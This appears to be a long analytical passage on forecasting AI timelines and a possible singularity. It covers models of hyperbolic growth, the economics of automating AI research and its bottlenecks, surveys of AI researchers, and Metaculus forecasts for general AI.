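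### How growth can reach infinity

A quantity x that grows exponentially, as in Kurzweil's equations, eventually passes any number one cares to name, but it is finite on every date. The result changes if its growth is proportional not to its level but to a higher power of the level:

dx/dt = c·x^(1+k), with k greater than zero.

The percentage growth rate now rises as x rises. Dividing both sides by x^(1+k) and integrating from a starting level x₀ gives

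x₀^(−k) − x^(−k) = k·c·t.

As x goes to infinity, x^(−k) falls to zero, which happens at the finite time t = 1/(k·c·x₀^k). The initial growth rate, g, is c·x₀^k, so this time equals 1/(k·g). A quantity that starts out growing at 10% a year reaches infinity in 10 years if k is 1, in 20 years if k is 0.5, in 100 years if k is 0.1, and never if k is zero.

Doubling times give the same result without calculus. Under this rule each doubling takes a fixed fraction q of the time of the last one, where q = 2^(−k). If the first doubling takes T years, the total for infinitely many doublings is

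T + qT + q²T + … = T/(1 − q).

For a fourteen-year gap between AGI and a singularity, the first doubling must take 7 years if q is 0.5, or 2.8 years if q is 0.8. For a one-year gap, the figures are six months and about ten weeks. If q is 1, every doubling takes as long as the first, so the total time grows without limit and there is no singularity. If q is more than 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. The table shows the results for a first doubling of 2.8 years.

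| q | Ten doublings (about 1,000-fold growth) | Infinity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.6 years | 5.6 years |
| 0.8 | 12.5 years | 14 years |
| 0.9 | 18 years | 28 years |
| 1 | 28 years | Never |
| 1.2 | 73 years | Never |

No physical quantity reaches infinity, so the date in the last column only marks a time by which the model must have stopped applying. The middle column may matter more, because someone who lived through a thousandfold increase in machine intelligence over 28 years might well call it a singularity, even though the growth was only exponential.

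In 1996 Yudkowsky published a series of this kind, which Chalmers quotes. It assumes that computing speed doubles after every two years of work. Once AIs do the work, the first doubling takes two years, but each doubling makes them think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, then six months, then three. With T = 2 and q = 0.5, the series adds up to four years. This assumes that all the work is thinking. If half of each original two-year cycle instead goes on building factories and waiting for chips, which faster thought does not shorten, the cycles take 2 years, 1.5, 1.25 and so on, never less than one. Ten doublings then take twelve years instead of four, and the total time grows without limit as the doublings continue.

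Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* contains a faster example. As Thorstad reports it, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold by 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18 months, which matches a q of about 0.58.

These calculations need a scale for measuring intelligence, and the choice of scale affects the result. Chess and Go ratings, for example, are logarithmic, so each additional 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by ten. Thorstad points out that exponential increases in computing have brought only linear gains in these ratings, but a linear gain in rating is exponential growth in the odds. Chalmers concedes that his argument would fail on some rescaled measures of intelligence. A claim that machine intelligence is growing exponentially therefore means little unless it specifies the measure.

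### Growth curves from history

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois applied an equation of this kind to world population. They reasoned that because people can communicate and cooperate, a larger population might cope better with its surroundings and grow faster. They fitted the equation to 24 population estimates, from the time of Christ to 1958, and the best fit had k close to 1. Their curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster did not really believe this would happen.

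As of early October 2026, the date is five weeks away. The equation gives a present population of about 1.7 trillion, roughly 200 times the actual number.

For decades the forecast looked good. Stuart Umpleby's list of follow-ups includes a 1987 item in *Science* headed "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and according to Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, population was still ahead of the equation in 1994. But the growth rate had peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half, as Roodman (2020) points out in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*. The equation required growth of only 1.7% in 1968 but 3.7% by 2000. Population had built up a lead over the curve and took about thirty years to lose it, and during that time the good fit to the level of population hid the failure of the mechanism.

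*End of the world in 2026?*, which dates the departure from the curve to around 2000, suggests that the model lacked a limit on resources. But growth slowed because women in most countries had fewer children as living standards rose, not because the world ran out of food. More people had once meant more ideas, more food and then more people, but more food no longer led to more people. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, argues that this cancelled the singularity and that AI might revive it, because money could then buy researchers directly.

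In 2006, Andrey Korotayev, Artemy Malkov and Daria Khaltourina revisited the population equation in the form dN/dt = aN², where k is exactly 1. Its solution is N = C/(t₀ − t), so the population doubles every time the interval before t₀ halves. *A Toy Model Mechanism for Greater-Than-Exponential Human Population Growth* describes their fit to the past ten thousand years as quite good. The longer record strengthens the case that the feedback once existed, but it doesn't restore the 2026 date because the feedback has stopped working for population.

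David Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, modelled gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. His series runs from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE (4 million people at a subsistence income of $400 each) to about $74 trillion in 2019. He included random shocks such as plagues and wars, hoping to make infinite output possible but not inevitable. Starting from 2019, however, there was still only a 1 in 10⁶⁹ chance in the model that output would never become infinite. The median date for infinite output was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. The 1 in 10⁶⁹ figure allows for shocks and for errors in fitting the model, but not for the chance that the model has the wrong form. The median is still 2047 in Roodman (2026), a later paper on the same approach.

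The model has some basis in ordinary economics. Suppose an economy doubles its labour, capital, skills and technology. Twice the labour, capital and skills, used twice as productively, yield four times the output. If people invest the same share of this larger output, they can add four times as much to each of the four inputs as before. Each input then triples, and output rises ninefold. Economists usually avoid this acceleration by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate for reasons outside their models. Roodman finds that assumption implausible over the long run, because richer societies spend more on research.

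Growth since 1990 has been slower and steadier than Roodman's model predicts. His simpler curve, which goes to infinity in 2047, puts world output at $500 trillion in 2037, which would have required growth averaging about 11% a year from 2019. When he added natural resources that economic activity can deplete, the model produced a collapse instead of an explosion. He treats the infinity as a sign of instability, not as a forecast of infinite wealth.

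The model behind his 2047 date also does not include AI. The date matches the researchers' median for HLMI, but neither is evidence for the other. The model cannot be used to estimate how long after AGI a singularity would occur, because that requires a model in which advances in AI speed up AI research.

### Automating AI research

Tom Davidson produced an early formal model of this feedback in 2023, centred on the supply of computing power. He was studying "takeoff", the transition from AI that automates some work to AI that can do all of it. He and three economists have since developed a more general theory, which covers networks of research fields and the money that better technology brings in.

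Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) build on that work in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They measure algorithmic efficiency by how little computing developers need to train a system to a given standard. They then ask by what percentage the rate of new improvements rises when efficiency rises by 1%, with the number of human researchers and the supply of computing held fixed. This percentage, which economists call an elasticity, is the exponent 1 + k in the equation for runaway growth. If it is below 1, progress slows. If it is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and if it is above 1, growth accelerates by itself.

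Gains in algorithmic efficiency affect the pace of discovery in two ways. Directly, past discoveries may make new ones easier or harder to find. Better algorithms also produce more capable AI, which does more of the research. Suppose that a 1% gain in efficiency raises the pace of discovery by 0.4% directly and by another 0.5% through more capable AI. The total is 0.9%, less than the original gain, so progress slows even if machines do all the research. If more capable AI adds 0.7% instead, the total is 1.1% and progress accelerates. Cunningham and colleagues therefore reject Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Historical estimates for software put the direct effect below 1% for each 1% gain in efficiency, so the outcome depends on how much AI adds.

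The earlier formula shows how sensitive the gap is. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency currently triples every year. If it were still doing so when AGI arrived, and the elasticity then stayed constant, the wait until the equation diverged would be:

| Total elasticity | Wait after AGI |
|---|---|
| 2 | 11 months |
| 1.5 | 1.8 years |
| 1.1 | 9 years |
| 1.065 | 14 years |
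| 1.02 | About 45 years |
| 1 or less | Endless |

A fourteen-year gap thus requires an elasticity just above the threshold. Nobody can measure the elasticity to within a few hundredths, so existing estimates are too imprecise to show whether the gap would be fourteen years or forty-five, or whether a singularity would occur.

Cunningham and colleagues attempt a rough calibration. They split the feedback into three factors, whose product must exceed 1:

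- *The return to research.* Algorithmic efficiency triples each year, and so, roughly, does the effort that goes into improving it, counting both staff and computing. The ratio of the two growth rates is about 1.
- *The response of AI capability to efficiency.* They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of AI systems into one score. On their scale this factor is about 6.5.
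- *The response of research to capability.* Almost no direct evidence exists, so they solve for the value it would need, which is 1/6.5, or about 0.15.

Acceleration would therefore sustain itself if one more point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. The paper compares two of Anthropic's Claude models, released in February 2025 and in 2026, which are 16 points apart. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff said that Claude made them about four times as productive. If the earlier model had no effect on productivity, a fourfold gain over 16 points comes to 9% a point, below the threshold. Reaching 15% a point would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

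The fourfold figure is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues say, because it comes from people judging their own work and because labour is only one input to research. But 9% is an average, and the latest models may add more per point than the early ones did.

The threshold is no more certain. One estimate they list, by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, is that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year. With that figure and the same growth in research effort, the return to research rises from 1 to about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, so the reported 9% would be enough. A twofold productivity gain, the top of the range in another survey of technical workers, comes to only about 4% a point and would fall short of either threshold. The calculation is mainly useful for identifying what to measure, and does not give good grounds for confidence that the feedback is still too weak.

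### Bottlenecks

Thorstad argues that good ideas become harder to find in nearly every field. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. The productivity of semiconductor research fell by a factor of eighteen between 1971 and 2014, and chips improved at a steady pace only because companies put in far more money and people. He adds that the difficulty lies in the problems themselves, so machine researchers would face it too.

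The objection is sound but does not settle the question, because the elasticity already accounts for it. In an intelligence explosion, each improvement would also increase research effort, as chip companies did by hiring. If ideas become twice as hard to find while the effective research force triples, discoveries still speed up. Nobody has measured whether research effort would keep pace with the growing difficulty of finding ideas over many rounds of improvement.

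The need for experiments may be a tighter limit. AI researchers test ideas by training systems, and in 2024 OpenAI used about a tenth of its research computing for the final training of its products and most of the rest for experiments. If a laboratory acquired a million automated researchers but no more chips, most of the researchers might have to wait to run their experiments. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used changes in the relative price of researchers and computing power to estimate how far additional researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power, but their results were inconclusive.

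One reply is that better AI earns money, which companies can spend on more chips. Cunningham and colleagues add this economic feedback to their model and show that it could sustain an acceleration even where the research feedback alone is too weak. But they expect it to act more slowly, because companies first have to win customers and build data centres. Growth by this route therefore fits a gap of years better than one of months.

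AI may also speed up only part of AI development. Suppose training a system requires two processes, each using half the computing, and AI makes only one of them more efficient. Even if that process no longer needed any computing, the total would fall only by half. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates for a time and then stalls unless AI starts to improve the other process too. They expect AI to help most with tasks whose results are easy to check, such as making code run faster, and less with designing new kinds of system. Progress could then explode by the measures that AI developers use while the wider economy changed little, and forecasters would disagree about whether a singularity had begun.

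Better algorithms may also need larger computers. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithmic progress has been faster for large training runs than for small ones. In the extreme case, a new method would be useless until somebody built a machine big enough to run it. Cunningham and colleagues suggest another explanation, that developers found methods suited to large machines because they were building large machines. If computing stopped growing, researchers might look for and find different methods.

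In a note published by METR (2026), a research group that measures what AI systems can do, two of the paper's authors wrote that the evidence for any of these bottlenecks is not overwhelming and that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Thorstad holds that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, which it has not received. The two positions are compatible because METR's researchers want to assess risk, for which a possibility they cannot exclude matters a good deal, while Thorstad is asking whether anyone should believe that the explosion will occur.

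Laboratories could narrow the disagreement. Cunningham and colleagues propose giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing, or, more cheaply, asking managers how much faster research would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. If doubling the researchers alone achieved almost nothing, a laboratory full of automated researchers would still be limited by its supply of chips.

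## Surveys of researchers and enthusiasts

Models of runaway growth need inputs that nobody has measured. Surveys avoid this problem by collecting forecasts from people who might know the answer. Since 1972, organisers have asked more than a dozen groups when AI will match human beings, and most of the median dates fall between 2035 and 2061. The similarity of these dates is weak evidence of agreement, because a change of wording in AI Impacts' 2023 survey moved the date by 69 years.

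### Polls before 2016

In 1972 Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, asked 67 British and American computer scientists how many years it would take for a computer to show adult human-level intelligence. One chose ten years, 17 chose twenty, 19 chose fifty and 25 chose more than fifty. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) gives these figures as percentages, but they add up to only 62, so they are probably numbers of people. If so, the median answer was fifty years, or 2022. AI Impacts points out that this conflicts with the common belief that early researchers were wildly optimistic, because people in more recent surveys have expected a shorter wait.

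Three later organisers also asked for a single date and got very different answers. In 2005 the sociologist William Bainbridge polled 26 contributors to reports on nanotechnology, biotechnology, computing and cognitive science, few of whom worked on AI. Their median estimate of when people would be able to build machines functionally equivalent to the human brain was 2085. In 2006, at a Dartmouth College conference for AI's fiftieth anniversary, 123 people voted on when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Fifty chose "more than 50 years" and fifty chose "never". In 2007 Bruce Klein, then at the AGI company Novamente, collected 888 answers to the question of when AI would surpass human-level intelligence, and the median fell between 2030 and 2050. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) describes Klein's respondents as mostly AI optimists,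 a bias that the size of the sample could not correct.

These answers, like Kurzweil's dates, came without probabilities. At AGI-09, a 2009 conference for people trying to build general AI, Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel asked 21 attendees for the years with a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of success. The median 50% year was 2040 for a machine that could pass the Turing test, which requires passing for human in conversation, and 2045 for one that could do Nobel-quality research.

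Sandberg and Bostrom used the same three probabilities at a Future of Humanity Institute conference in January 2011. They asked about machines that could substitute for people in virtually all cognitive tasks, including those that need scientific creativity or social skills. About 41% of attendees replied, and the median was 2050. Sandberg and Bostrom told readers to take the results "with a large grain of salt" because the group was small and self-selected. At about the same time, Alexander Kruel interviewed 37 people, around half of whom worked on AGI. He asked only about science, mathematics, engineering and programming, and the median was 2035.

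In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom tried to reach beyond the enthusiasts by inviting 549 people from four groups: participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, participants in two AGI conferences at Oxford, members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the 100 most cited living authors in AI. They defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The overall median dates were 2022 for a 10% chance of HLMI, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%. But 72 of the 170 replies came from the AGI conferences, and the most cited authors gave a median of 2050 for a 50% chance. The overall mean for a 50% chance was later than the median, at 2081, because respondents could choose any year up to 5000.

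### The AI Impacts surveys

Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led the largest series of surveys, with rounds in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. Her team writes to every researcher it can reach who has recently published at leading AI venues. The first two rounds covered two machine-learning conferences, and the later two covered six conferences and journals. All four used the strict definition of HLMI, which covers every task and includes a condition on price.

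The team did not publish the December 2024 results until September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the team sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies. It analysed 1,580 of them after excluding those from people it had invited by mistake. The forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2042.

The table gives the middle answer for the first four surveys, whose organisers did not ask for probabilities.

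| Survey | Replies (response rate) | Event | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michie, 1972 | 67 | Intelligence at adult human level | – | 2022 | – |
| Bainbridge, 2005 | 26 | Machines equivalent to the brain | – | 2085 | – |
| Dartmouth conference, 2006 | 123 | Every aspect of human intelligence | – | After 2056 | – |
| Klein, 2007 | 888 | AI surpasses human level | – | 2030–2050 | – |
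| AGI-09, 2009 | 21 | Turing test | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Future of Humanity Institute, 2011 | 35 (41%) | Virtually all cognitive tasks | 2028 | 2050 | 2150 |
| Kruel, 2011–12 | 37 | Science, mathematics, engineering and programming | 2025 | 2035 | 2070 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 (31%) | Most professions, at a typical human's standard | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | Authors at two conferences | HLMI | – | 2061 | – |
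| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 (17%) | HLMI | 2029 | 2060 | – |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 (15%) | HLMI | 2027 | 2047 | – |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | 2,052 (10%) | HLMI | – | 2042 | – |

Some accounts of the 2022 survey give the date as 2059, the figure Grace (2022) reported in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* before the final analysis.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI Impacts calculates its dates from researchers' forecasts. Each person supplies three pairs of a year and a probability. The team fits a smooth curve to each person's three points, averages the curves, and takes the year in which the average reaches 50%. This is different from taking the middle researcher's answer. Suppose two researchers give 2035 as their 50% year, while a third gives 2100 and sees almost no chance before 2060. The middle answer is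 2035, but the average probability in 2035 is only about a third, so the combined date is later. Sceptics therefore have more influence on the 2047 date than they would on an ordinary median.

### One event, several dates

Full automation of labour should not come much later than HLMI, because occupations consist of tasks. But the gap between the two dates in the 2023 survey was not a fluke, since a similar one has appeared in every round:

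| Survey | HLMI | Full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The team assigned questions at random, and the samples are too large for chance to plausibly explain a gap of decades. Grace and colleagues do not know what causes it, but they point to two differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. That difference seems too weak to be the main cause. The 2023 survey's forecast for full automation was a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116. Linear interpolation puts the chance by 2047 at about 15%, compared with 50% for HLMI. For disruption to explain the difference, respondents would have to see a roughly 70% chance that something like a war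 or an economic collapse derails science by then.

The other difference is what people had just been thinking about. People asked about full automation first had to estimate when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured a surgeon, and then a job even harder to automate, will probably give a later date than someone who reads an abstract definition. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI Impacts Survey* that "every task" is a very demanding standard. Many respondents may have read it more loosely, to mean AI about as capable as people. If so, 2047 is closer to a forecast for AGI than for HLMI as AI Impacts defines it.

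A second framing effect appears even when the event and its definition stay the same. Half of the respondents named the years by which the probability of HLMI would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the probability that it would arrive within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The first group's answers imply a 50% chance of HLMI by 2040 (within 17 years), and the second group's by 2057 (within 34 years). The published date of 2047 combines both groups' answers.

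Grace and colleagues also tried an indirect method that Robin Hanson had used earlier. They asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it, then projected that rate forward. The median projection was human-level performance in 19 years, or 2042. When Hanson asked about ten experts a similar question, around half said their fields had covered 5% to 10% of the distance in twenty years. At that rate, the whole distance would take at least two centuries.

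The 2023 survey of AI researchers therefore yields an expected date of 2040, 2042, 2047, 2057 or 2116, depending on the event, the wording of the question and the method of combining answers. A quoted year means little without these details. This also limits how precisely any survey can support a date such as 2037. Switching between two reasonable ways of asking about HLMI moves the result by 17 years, more than the 14 years between 2037 and 2051.

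### From human-level AI to the singularity

Few researchers have given a date for the singularity itself. Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to assume that human-level AI would exist at some point, then estimate the chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of it and within thirty years. AI Impacts has asked a similar question about AI vastly better than humans at all professions, and another about a dramatic speed-up in technological progress.

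The last column below shows where a straight line between the two median probabilities crosses 50%. This estimate is crude because the median probability may not rise steadily between the two points.

| Respondents and event | Within 2 years | Within 30 years | Reaches 50% after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, all groups: superintelligence | 10% | 75% | 19 years |
| AGI conferences | 15% | 90% | 15 years |
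| Philosophy and theory conference | 10% | 60% | 24 years |
| Greek AI association | 5% | 55% | 27 years |
| 100 most cited authors | 5% | 50% | 30 years |
| AI Impacts, 2023: AI vastly better than humans | 10% | 60% | 24 years |
| AI Impacts, 2023: dramatic technological speed-up | 20% | 80% | 16 years |

The fourteen-year gap between 2037 and 2051 is slightly shorter than any of these. It is closest to the views of the AGI conference participants, who would have given about a 47% chance of superintelligence within fourteen years of HLMI. The most cited authors would have given about 24%. All the groups thought a jump within two years unlikely, so they did not expect the fastest versions of Good's intelligence explosion.

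AI Impacts also presented respondents with a modern form of Good's argument, that if AI does nearly all research, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. In both 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave this an "even chance" of being broadly correct. That seems more favourable than the 20% chance of a dramatic speed-up within two years, but the argument is only that the feedback *could* have this effect, which people can accept without expecting an explosion.

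Enthusiasts have given shorter intervals, ten years in LessWrong's 2023 survey and three and a half in the Effective Altruism Forum's polls. But the Terasem survey of transhumanists showed that interest in the subject doesn't always produce an early date. The forum voters named two dates, while the researchers gave probabilities for two fixed periods. Wording alone shifted the date of HLMI by 17 years, so it could account for much of the difference between the two groups' intervals.

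In a newer poll, from early October 2026, Cybernews surveyed 103 people who had published or contributed to AI research. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, the poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human. Of the respondents, 22.3% thought AGI already existed, another 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five. While self-improvement is supposed to follow AGI, 26.2% thought that AI could already improve itself with little human help. Only 5.9% thought superintelligence existed.

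Two thirds of the respondents put AGI at most five years away, but 52.4% thought it needed a fundamental breakthrough. At least 18% must therefore have held both views and expected the breakthrough within five years. The sample is too small and too loosely defined to compare with AI Impacts' series, and the definition of AGI is much less demanding than that of HLMI.

### Who answers

People who believe that human-level AI is near are more likely to work on it, attend conferences about it and answer questions about it. AI Impacts adds that people generally underestimate how long their own projects will take. Both tendencies would make AGI researchers' forecasts too early. But these researchers also have the most relevant knowledge, so discarding their answers would remove useful information as well as bias.

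Müller and Bostrom asked four groups the same questions, so their data give a rough measure of how much forecasts depend on who is surveyed. The median year for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2040 among the AGI conference participants and between 2048 and 2050 in the other groups. This difference of eight to ten years matters, but it is smaller than the 17-year difference that came from rewording AI Impacts' question. Response rates also varied widely, from 65% among the AGI conference participants, who knew the organisers, to 10% among the Greek researchers.

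A low response rate is a problem if the people who reply think differently from those who do not. About 85% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 did not take part, nor did about 90% in 2024, and groups that large could in principle hold almost any view. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which Grace wrote in 2025, gives several reasons to think that the bias is small. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and the team paid participants, $50 in many cases, so that people with no special interest in the topic would also reply. About 95% of those who started the 2023 survey finished it. Grace compares this with a survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues, which had a response rate of 4% and apparently excluded 20% of its completed questionnaires. AI Impacts itself dropped 23% of the replies to its 2024 survey, but it did so because those people should not have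 been invited.

The team also looked up details of people who had not responded. Women took part at about two thirds of the average rate. Researchers who had studied as undergraduates in Asia took part at 84% of that rate, and those who replied expected HLMI sooner than other respondents did. A fully representative sample would therefore probably have given a slightly earlier date, whereas critics of enthusiast surveys would expect a later one.

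AI Impacts finds its participants through academic conferences and journals, where the leading AI companies now publish less, so its sample probably has too few of their staff. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), and found the academics more sceptical about explosive growth than the staff of the top laboratories. Including more laboratory staff would probably make AI Impacts' forecast dates earlier. It is less clear that it would make them more accurate, because these researchers see systems before the public does but, like the AGI enthusiasts of 2012, would be judging their own project.

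### Anchors and expertise

People asked for probabilities at 10, 20 and 50 years may take those numbers as a hint about the relevant range, which could explain why this format produces later dates. Ezra Karger and colleagues, whom Grace and colleagues cite, found a far larger effect among college graduates, whose estimates of the existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when the question included examples of very unlikely events. AI researchers are more used to numbers, so the effect on them may be smaller.

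Another possible anchor is a fixed distance from the present. Müller and Bostrom warn that predictions of human-level AI tend to cluster "in 25 years or so", whenever the question is asked. But the 50% year given by AI Impacts' respondents was 45 years away in 2016, 37 in 2022, 24 in 2023 and 18 at the end of 2024. That distance would not have shrunk by more than half if people were only repeating a conventional one.

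Knowing how to build AI systems is also different from knowing how to forecast them. When Müller and Bostrom asked which approaches would contribute most to HLMI, 47.9% of their respondents chose cognitive science. Artificial neural networks, which underlie today's leading systems, came fourth with 39.6%. In the same survey, 17.8% said that no method would ever contribute, but only 4.1% said that HLMI would never have a 50% chance of existing, so some respondents must not have checked that their answers were consistent.

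The 2023 survey has a related weakness. Only 7.6% of its respondents said they had thought extensively about the timing of smarter-than-human AI. AI Impacts rightly uses this figure to show that activists did not dominate the sample, but it also means that most respondents had given the question limited thought before the survey. A researcher who works on making image classifiers run faster may have no better idea than an informed outsider of when machines will replace surgeons.

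### What repeated surveys can detect

Grace replies to these criticisms by arguing that policymakers have to guess about the future anyway, and that the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is making the decision. She treats the dates as rough estimates. Averaging can help because errors in different directions partly cancel out, but it does not remove errors that most respondents share. If nearly everyone pictures the same hard-to-automate job, a sample of 2,000 will be wrong by about as much as a sample of 50.

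Repeated surveys are easier to defend, because a bias that stays constant cannot explain a change between rounds, and AI Impacts has kept its main questions almost identical since 2016. Researchers did change their minds between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. The forecast date for HLMI moved thirteen years earlier and the date for full automation 48 years earlier. Both changes were statistically significant among respondents who named years. The expansion from two venues to six does not explain them, since authors from the original two gave answers very similar to those of the full sample. Even the question framing that produced the later 2023 forecast gave 34 years, compared with 37 years in the combined 2022 forecast.

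It is harder to say what they learned. Both surveys asked about 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry and writing a good school essay. The forecast dates for these tasks moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of the 32 moved later. If the events of 2023 had shown that progress was much faster, the dates for near-term tasks should have moved more. Perhaps ChatGPT mainly made human-level AI seem more plausible, which could shift a distant date by decades without much effect on forecasts for tasks like folding laundry.

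The HLMI date has moved earlier in all three rounds since 2016, by one, thirteen and five years. A well-calibrated forecaster should not be able to predict the direction of her next revision, because she would already have made it, so a run of changes in one direction may be a sign of poor calibration. Three could easily be chance, though, and the date for full automation moved 28 years later in 2022 before it started to move earlier. But if researchers have been slow to absorb the pace of progress, 2042 is still too late, and the next round should move the date earlier again.

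## Forecasting platforms and panels

Unlike AI Impacts' surveys of researchers, forecasting platforms score each forecaster once the outcome is known. They publish questions and let people revise their answers at any time. On Metaculus, a public platform of this kind, about 1,900 people have forecast when general AI will arrive.

### From many curves to one date

A Metaculus user answers a question about a date by drawing a curve that spreads probability over the possible years. Like AI Impacts, the site averages everyone's latest curves and takes the median of the result, but it gives more weight to recent forecasts. It also publishes the quartiles, the years by which the averaged curve gives a 25% and a 75% probability.

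Suppose three users give an event an 80%, a 50% and a 20% chance of happening by 2035. With equal weights the average is 50%, so the published median is 2035. If the 80% forecast is the newest and counts double, the average rises to 57.5%, and the median moves earlier even though nobody has changed their forecast. On a question with n forecasters, roughly √n new forecasts are enough to move the median substantially. With 1,900 forecasters that is about 44, so the published date depends heavily on who has forecast recently.

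### What counts as general AI

Metaculus has one question about the first "weakly general" AI system and another about the first "general" one. Both dates are for a single system that somebody has devised, tested and publicly announced, so a laboratory's secret system would not count. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* outlines the weak criteria, which are tasks that a typical college graduate could do easily:

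- pass a text-only Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize
- score at least 90% on a test of what pronouns refer to in sentences where only common sense settles it
- solve the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, from a picture of the page
- explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*

The general criteria are harder. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* has a copy from March 2026:

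- pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges do their best to unmask the machine
- control a robot that assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari, or something equivalent, from written instructions
- average at least 90% on a set of exam questions from many fields, compiled by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues
- solve at least 90% of the problems in part of APPS, a set of programming exercises, at the first attempt

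An older version, which Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copied, also required a score of at least 75% in every subject of the exam set. Forecasts from different years are therefore not about exactly the same event.

According to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, the criteria can be both too strict and too lenient. Robotics lags behind other kinds of AI, so the model-car criterion could delay the date until long after machines can do most office work. But a system could also meet all four criteria and still be unable to do most remote jobs, because it couldn't carry out a long project or have an original scientific idea. In *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, a market on the play-money betting site Manifold, seven traders put the chance at 76% that the first system to meet the criteria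 would not deserve to be called an AGI. Seven people are too few to give the figure much weight, but the worry is reasonable.

### How the medians moved

The medians below come from saved Metaculus pages and from reports at the time, including World Economic Forum's *Here's how experts see AI developing over the coming years* (2023) and *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*

| When people made the forecasts | Weakly general AI | General AI |
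|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2050 early in the year, 2032 in August | About 2070 |
| October 2021 | 2047 | – |
| Spring 2022 | 2042, then 2036 | Mid-2057 |
| Autumn 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| Spring 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 |
| December 2024 | December 2026 | 2031 |
| February 2025 | – | April 2030 |
| July–August 2025 | May 2027 | July 2032 |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| March 2026 | – | September 2032 |
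| Mid-May 2026 or later | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The general median on Metaculus fell from mid-2057 to 2037 in less than a year, passing 2037 in the winter of 2022–23. It was 2040 in November, 2039 in a review that Epoch AI compiled around the turn of the year, and 2031 by spring. A Metaculus date of 2037 is therefore more than three years out of date. The median had fallen to 2030 by February 2025, then rose to June 2033, and is two and a half years earlier in the latest figures. The upper quartile is now October 2036, so the forecasters still give roughly a one-in-four chance to 2037 or later.

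In 2023 a participant in the discussion *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* fitted a straight line to Metaculus's median forecasts for general AI, which had been falling by 5.5 years per year. If the trend had continued, AGI would have arrived on 9 October 2025, when the forecast date on the line matched the current date. A line fitted only to forecasts made since the start of 2022 gave 31 October 2023. No AGI had met Metaculus's criteria by either date.

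Some of the movement may come from changes in who was forecasting. Leong (2022) reported in *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* that the weak median had fallen from 2042 to 2036. Readers replied that the number of forecasters had grown from 284 to 354 in a month. Seventy newcomers are about four times the square root of 284, so they could have moved the median even if no earlier forecaster had changed their mind.

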